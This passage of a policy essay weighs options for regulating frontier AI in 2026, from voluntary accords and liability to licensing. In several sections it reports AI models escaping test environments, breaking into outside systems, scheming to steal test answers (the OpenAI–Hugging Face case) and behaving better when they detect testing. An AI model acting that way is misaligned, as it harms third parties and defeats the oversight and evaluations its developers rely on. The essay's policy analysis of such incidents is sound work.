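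The accord also has no deadlines, sets no level of danger at which work must stop, and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. If an auditor reports that the controls are failing, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the company may keep training or selling the model in the meantime. The auditors report to the board, not to the public. The company is therefore promising to inspect and repair its controls, which hardly limits what it can develop.

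Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and receive a favourable report. Schellman sells audits of this kind, so Desai has an interest in strict rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave this gap.

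The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Sacks seemed to consider the matter more or less finished, and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The government did not leave the companies alone for long. By mid-October its AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had taken its first "action". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told the laboratories to report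 such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The missing deadlines came on December 3, just over nine weeks after the signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

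It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept the accord, because none of these deadlines had passed by early December. Some of them will be easy to meet. The leading laboratories already employ safety teams, and Anthropic has given METR access, though to study the pace of research rather than whether the safety controls worked. A better test will come when an auditor finds a problem that would be expensive to fix.

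### How earlier promises have held up

The companies had made stronger promises before. From 2023 the main laboratories published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and describe how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them, including, in several frameworks, a promise to stop.

| Date | Who | The promise, or the change to it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training of stronger models if safety measures fall behind |
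| December 2023 | OpenAI | Do not develop a model further if its risk remains "critical" after safeguards |
| May 2024 | 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul | Do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the 2023 promise; would delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

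Both revisions made one company's restraint depend on what its competitors were doing. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really shifted, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by a single company made little sense while its competitors were racing ahead. That is reasonable for one company to think, but if every company thinks it, none of them will stop, and their promises will be weakest when competition is most intense.

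An industry-wide agreement could have solved this problem, and the White House accord was an opportunity to make one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all promised in the Seoul commitments "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not make it safe enough. The accord that the same five companies signed two years later contains no such promise.

The companies have done better at admitting accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, a sacrifice that no law required, and Anthropic has begun to impose short delays on itself. But OpenAI stopped only after the break-ins, and several of these incidents happened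 at companies that already had safety frameworks.

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 added to the doubts. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

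Two resignations don't show what the thousands of people who stayed think, and neither proves that a particular model was unsafe. Robinson's is stronger evidence about self-policing, because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw to learn what OpenAI has found. His complaint also fits the account of executives who ignored warnings. OpenAI's two-week pause partly supports its reply, but "when needed" leaves that judgment to the company.

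### How much safety a delay would buy

This record weakens the case for trusting the companies, but it does not rebut the argument that delay would cause deaths. The usual reply is that a delay could also save lives by giving researchers time to prevent a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, about 8.3 billion people, a delay that lowers its probability by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to lower the probability to offset the deaths it causes.

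| Share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent | Deaths from a one-year delay | Reduction in the risk of extinction that would balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.007 percentage points |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Even if AI would abolish death, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the case for safety over speed is much stronger if one also counts the people who could live in the future, because extinction would prevent all their lives.

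In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today and favours speed much more than in his earlier argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now living will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. On many of his assumptions, people should accept even a high chance of catastrophe. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because safety may improve fastest when researchers have the finished system to study.

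Which side is right depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, more than on how large the risk is. Andreessen considers it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill humanity, so he sees no such risk for a delay to reduce. But someone who thinks extinction is likely should also oppose a delay if researchers would learn nothing from it, or if China would use the time to catch up and take fewer precautions.

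Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. If the risk is 10% and a year of extra safety work would remove a tenth of it, the risk would fall by one percentage point, enough to justify the delay on every row of the table. If the year removed only a hundredth of the risk, the delay would still be worthwhile if AI would prevent 5% of deaths, but not if it would prevent all of them.

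Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would improve safety, and the effect probably depends on when the delay comes and what people do with it. Amodei based his objection to a pause in 2023 on timing. In 2026 OpenAI spent its two-week delay working to repair a specific security failure.

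## The case for limiting uses rather than development

Banning harmful uses of AI avoids most of the drawbacks of delaying development, because companies can keep training better models. Supporters want legislators to forbid particular uses and hold companies liable for the damage they cause, without limiting how capable models can be. Much existing AI law works roughly this way. This approach deals fairly well with harm from products and their users, but badly with harm that starts inside an AI company.

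### AI as a normal technology

The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

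Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment, since a model does little until someone uses it. The same ability can also be useful or harmful depending on the context. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing attack, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. Refusing all such requests would block honest users, and criminals could disguise their requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

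They then argue that deployment is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as which defendants will reoffend, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals also have good reason to be careful. The health-software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity measurably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. If AI spreads as slowly, regulators will have time to see what goes wrong in each industry and write rules for it.

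This step has held up worst over time. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. But AI companies adopt new models much faster than hospitals do, because they understand the tools and have no customer to persuade. At OpenAI, agents overtook the human staff in hours worked within about three months.

Finally, supporters of limiting uses argue that restricting who may build AI would fail and leave society weaker. The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce a restriction. A restriction would also leave more products depending on fewer models, so a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread easily in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.

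Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks. They want early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. These measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be unusually dangerous. They also favour wide access to powerful models, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

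Advocates of limiting uses are not persuaded by calculations that weigh deaths from delaying AI against a percentage risk of extinction, because there is no record of similar past events from which to estimate the percentage. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on such a contested forecast. Their complaint about the numbers is fair, but without a reliable estimate, nobody can show that the risk is small enough to ignore either.

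### The argument after the events of 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not of danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI was abnormal, partly because it develops abilities its makers do not foresee. He suggested that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

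Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), conceding that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations, which are slow to adopt it. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They pointed to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been finding flaws at a superhuman rate for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more because they have deeper access to their own systems.

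They also accepted that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind, so they proposed using those months to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. By their own account, the US government had done little of this work, which is a serious weakness because the protection depends on someone funding it.

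OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus complained that people were dealing with AI's problems by "afterthought, rather than forethought". Sinha (2026) drew the opposite lesson from the alarm, arguing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of superintelligent machines escaping human oversight misdirects public concern and derails regulation. Narayanan likewise argued in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), that past technologies are still a useful guide for AI.

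*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing AI development could hold back a country's defences while its adversaries improved their attacks.

None of this is an argument against laws on present harms. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that the two authors' reasoning does not extend to laws on misinformation or deepfakes. Europe has gone furthest with such laws.

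### Uses that European law forbids

The EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. The bans cover both selling and using such systems, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm is likely |
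| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only where significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | Only where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime | AI may support a human assessment that rests on facts |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping |
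| Inferring emotions at work or in school | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searches for missing people, imminent threats, and suspects in serious crimes |

A ninth ban, on "nudification" apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban suits the use-based approach well because the victims are real people, the harm is already happening, and nobody has to forecast what future models will do. But it may be hard to enforce against an anonymous developer outside Europe who builds an app on a downloadable image model.

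The same amendment also weakened the Act by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies that sell these systems will have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were supposed to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment came into force six days earlier and moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

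The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. But it also suggests that rules on uses are no safer politically than rules on models. Rules on uses affect banks, employers and schools as well as software companies, so many organisations have a reason to ask for more time. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that categories of use are crude, because "hiring" can cover both a system that rejects applicants and one that only turns scanned forms into text.

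The Act also regulates general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but the Act sets no limit on capability.

### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

California regulators recently restricted a system that was already in service. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get past Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and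 barred them from freeways on November 11, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order restricted Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and deployment.

Waymo had already tried to solve this problem itself. It paused freeway rides in May, and Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes a spokesperson who expected to resume them soon. The DMV had also imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction zones on May 18. When the problem recurred, the DMV took over the decision about resuming. Its new ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

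The order was narrow and worked quickly. Waymo kept running on city streets, and the DMV did not have to decide whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall. (Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.) The order also had an effect outside California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market.

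This success depended on a permit. California has licensed driverless testing and deployment since 2018, and in April 2026 the DMV gave itself more oversight and enforcement powers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that Cruise, an earlier rival, fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Developers of general-purpose models hold no such permit in California, so no regulator there could restrict their models in the same way. The best example of a limit on use is therefore also an argument for licensing, at least for dangerous uses.

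### Disclosure and audit laws

American states have mostly asked frontier developers for information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

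New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws.

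All three laws impose duties rather than caps, and their fines are small. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest size to which the heaviest duties apply.

California's law gives companies' promises some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, including any promise in it to stop training. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law left out that ban.

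### Liability

Liability applies after harm has occurred, and how well it deters a company depends on whether victims can win in court. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points. It prevents $2 million of damage on average, so a company that expects to pay for its accidents should take it. But if victims can prove their case only a quarter of the time, the precaution saves the company $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

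It is often hard to prove that AI caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than advance restrictions do, but they list uncertain causation among liability's drawbacks. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users. Florida is suing OpenAI over risks to children, and it may be similarly difficult to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a child's life.

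European law will soon make some of these cases easier. From December 9, 2026, revised EU rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts will be able to presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, only individuals can claim compensation under these rules, so they would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

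### Harm that starts inside the company

The July break-ins are the hardest case for limiting only uses, because they began in an internal test. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable". According to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), the models made their own plan to steal the answers to the test and took tens of thousands of automated actions in pursuing it.

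Existing law does little about a case like this. None of the EU's bans covers what happened, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-ins, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Three days later it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but the main American hacking law punishes intentional intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one.

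The incident also undermines two of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected a badly behaved system to fail in some minor setting long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the failure harmed outsiders. They also object that restrictions on AI companies burden toolmakers for other people's crimes. That objection does not apply when the company's own agents do the damage without a criminal directing them.

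Supporters of limiting uses could fairly reply that resilience worked. The damage was small, and Sherman notes that a Chinese open-source model helped the defenders, so tighter restrictions on who may release models might have left Hugging Face worse off. This is a good point about the July incident, but it is less reassuring about more capable agents pursuing something more valuable than test answers.

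Use-based limits could also cover a company's internal use of a model without capping what the model can do. A law could require companies to run dangerous tests only on computers isolated from the internet, much as governments set containment rules for laboratories that handle viruses. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

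Limits on use can't be separated from limits on development when a company uses AI for its own AI research. A rule against using a model to build its successor is a limit on development, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. Anthropic accepts that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to become automated gradually, in which case society can probably leave development alone and adapt as it goes. If they are wrong, the most dangerous use of AI will be inside the companies that develop it, out of customers' sight.

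### Systems with a stated purpose

David Krueger, a specialist in responsible AI, has proposed use-based rules that would apply to developers before anything goes wrong. According to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*, he wants companies to give their AI tools "clear and well-scoped purposes" and to prove that the tools are fit for them. Companies would also report data showing whether people were using a product for something else. For example, a hospital could buy a system that had passed tests for reading X-rays, and the regulator would know if people had begun asking it for prescriptions.

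One objection is that general-purpose models have no specific purpose. Developers sell them for writing code, drafting contracts and planning holidays, and customers keep finding new uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the developer of such a model cannot manage the risks of every setting in which people use it, because nobody can foresee them all.

A regulator could instead apply Krueger's rule to finished products such as the X-ray reader, which has a purpose even if the model underneath it does not. But this would leave out general chatbots and coding agents, which include some of the most capable products on the market. If the rule did cover them, its effect would depend largely on how specific a purpose had to be. Accepting "assisting the user" would allow almost anything, while a strict definition would keep general-purpose models off the market.

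Governments have avoided this choice in aviation by regulating at several stages. American regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies and also make rules for its pilots, maintenance and passengers, according to a Lawfare article written soon after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Krueger thinks the "safest, sanest" option is to stop racing to make AI smarter. He wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, rather than relying on their stated purposes alone.

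## The case for licensing the most capable models

Most rules let a company go ahead with a new model and penalise the company if something goes wrong. A licence makes the company show beforehand that its model is safe enough. This approach suits harms that nobody could undo or that no company could afford to compensate. It also binds every developer, so a company can take time to test its model without fearing that a less careful competitor will overtake it.

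### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to settle six things:

1. Which models need a licence. The trigger might be the size of the training run, the model's abilities or the company's revenue.
2. Who tests them. The examiners could be government staff or private specialists whom the government approves. They need access before release, preferably to a version without safeguards as well, so that they can see what the model could do if someone got around them.
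3. What standard applies. The law could set a maximum chance of serious harm, or require the benefits to outweigh the risks.
4. Who can refuse. An official or a court could reject the model, or approve it with conditions, such as release only to vetted customers.
5. How the company can appeal. The law has to decide who carries the burden of proof and whether the model stays off the market in the meantime.
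6. What happens after approval. The company would report accidents, the authority could suspend the licence, and a large change to the model would require a new review.

A licence to release a model does not cover what the company does with it before release, such as the internal test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A licence to train would come early enough, but the examiners would have to judge a model that does not exist yet from its design and the behaviour of its predecessors. One compromise is to test the finished model before the company uses it internally.

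If each licensing review took 30 days, every release would also come 30 days late, but the delays would not add up as long as the company could train its next model during the review. The assumptions behind the estimate of 3.1 million deaths from a one-year delay probably overstate the harm, but under them a 30-day delay would lead to about 250,000 deaths, and a review without a deadline could lead to far more.

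### Aircraft and medicines

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The FAA approves the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers. As a rule of thumb, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. After approval, airlines report faults, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type.

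Medicines are the other common comparison. A drug company tests a new medicine in animals and then in several rounds of human trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits against the side effects. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline.

Neither aircraft certification nor drug testing can be applied completely to language models. Aircraft engineers can estimate the probability of a rare failure because they understand how metal fatigues and have a century of crash investigations to draw on. Nobody can calculate a comparable probability for a language model. Drug trials work because the patients resemble the people who will later take the medicine, but a few examiners cannot reproduce everything that millions of users, some of them malicious, will try with a model. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better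 during it.

The timetable of drug approval would be far too slow for AI models. ChatGPT turned four on November 30, 2026, so a seven-year review begun at its launch would still have had three years to run. But AI tests can be much quicker than clinical trials, because examiners can run thousands of them in a day and don't have to wait to see how patients respond.

AI models also differ from aircraft in how easily they can be recalled. The FAA could ground Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, because airlines knew where every aircraft was. A developer can act even faster to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, they lose control of it, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An authority that wrongly approved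 an open-weight model could not correct its mistake, so it would have good reason to be stricter with such models.

### Choosing a trigger

Most laws on frontier AI start from a compute threshold, partly because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before it begins. The estimate depends on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a simple formula:

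training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters and 10 trillion (10¹³) training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a seventeenth of California's 10²⁶. Increasing both numbers slightly more than fourfold, to about 410 billion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, would cross California's threshold.

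The formula covers only the initial training. Developers now also spend a lot of computation on reinforcement learning, and a threshold that left it out would miss much of what makes recent models capable. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, uses California's figure and counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards it. But developers can also train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, which passes on abilities with little computation, and the bill does not mention the computation that went into the larger model.

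A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when a law comes into force would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. The compute needed would fall to a tenth of the threshold in about 27 months, or 17 to 47 months across the plausible range. After four years it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 100-billion-parameter model in the example takes to train. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023, when people did nearly all the research, so the current pace may well be faster.

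The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles this problem backwards. A new official at the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but could only raise them. Raising them can make sense, because frontier models become ordinary products over time and the rules would otherwise cover more and more small companies. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus does not become safer when the next developer can build it with a tenth of the computation. An official who could also lower the thresholds could deal with both problems.

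A capability trigger measures the danger more directly. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes one that President Trump ordered in June 2026, a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and examiners may miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools or instructions. With a secret benchmark, developers also can't be sure whether the rule covers them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

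Revenue and spending triggers are also meant to spare companies that could not afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty, continuous outside assessment, for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a secret project and sold nothing would be exempt from that duty, even though its model might be the most dangerous.

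| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Better algorithms make it outdated |
| Capability | After training | Tests can miss an ability |
| Revenue | At any time | Says little about danger |

It makes sense to use compute to decide which models examiners must test, and capability to decide which ones need restrictions. Costs can fairly be shared according to revenue, but low revenue is a poor reason to exempt a dangerous model.

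### What reformers have proposed

Amodei favoured only disclosure rules until 2026 because he thought lawmakers did not know enough about the risks to write good safety requirements. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary rules. When the company wrote a rigid list of requirements in advance, items that mattered very little could take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list.

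By June he believed the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Models above a compute threshold would undergo compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and protect it against political favouritism. (By November he wanted the government to be able to block training too.)

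Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a new standards body for AI. saanyaojha's *Please Look Up* reports that he modelled it partly on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would fund the body but not control it. Developers would submit powerful models before release, and experts would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Eventually, developers might have to pass the tests to sell in the United States, and the requirement would also cover foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a wider slowdown if the risks become unmanageable.

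FINRA has power over its members because stockbrokers generally need to belong to it and it can expel them. An AI body would need similar legal backing before anyone had to obey it. Hassabis's plan would amount to another voluntary audit until market access depended on the body's tests.

The FRONTIER Act has got furthest in Congress, though it is still at an early stage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no later action as of September.

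The bill would license examiners rather than models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves weapons, certain crimes the model commits without human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

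This standard is closer to drug approval than to Amodei's comparison with aircraft, and it would be hard to apply. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits but sees a 1% chance that it will help someone kill a million people. If the verifier values each life at $13 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $130 billion and the model fails. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $13 billion and the model passes. No existing test can reliably tell a 1% chance of such an event from a 0.1% chance. Passing the model would also mean accepting a 0.1% chance of a million deaths, which no aviation regulator would do.

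If a model failed its assessment, the verifier would prescribe corrections, but the failure alone would not stop the model. The verifier would have to alert the commerce secretary only if it found an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to do so. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the full order only with fresh findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

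These orders could cover development and internal use as well as release, so the secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop its July test, but only if somebody had recognised the danger in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, and a verifier would have had three days just to report what it found.

In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, is negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. *Sen.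 Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Cantwell, also a Democrat, published a plan in October for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing.

Most of these proposals would let a developer release its model unless somebody intervened, so they are not true licensing schemes. Hassabis's plan would become one if market access depended on passing a test. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes an approval rule, as part of a much broader ban.

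### The licensing system nobody voted for

While Congress debated, the Trump administration began deciding which models the public could use. It had become alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access before release, and that the final order cut this to 30.

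The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that Trump could not have imposed one through this order anyway, because he would have needed a new law from Congress or authority from an existing law, which the order did not invoke.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took another route by applying export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users until July 1, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

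OpenAI was more cautious with its next release. On June 26 it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for the restriction, and OpenAI had given it the partners' names. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release.

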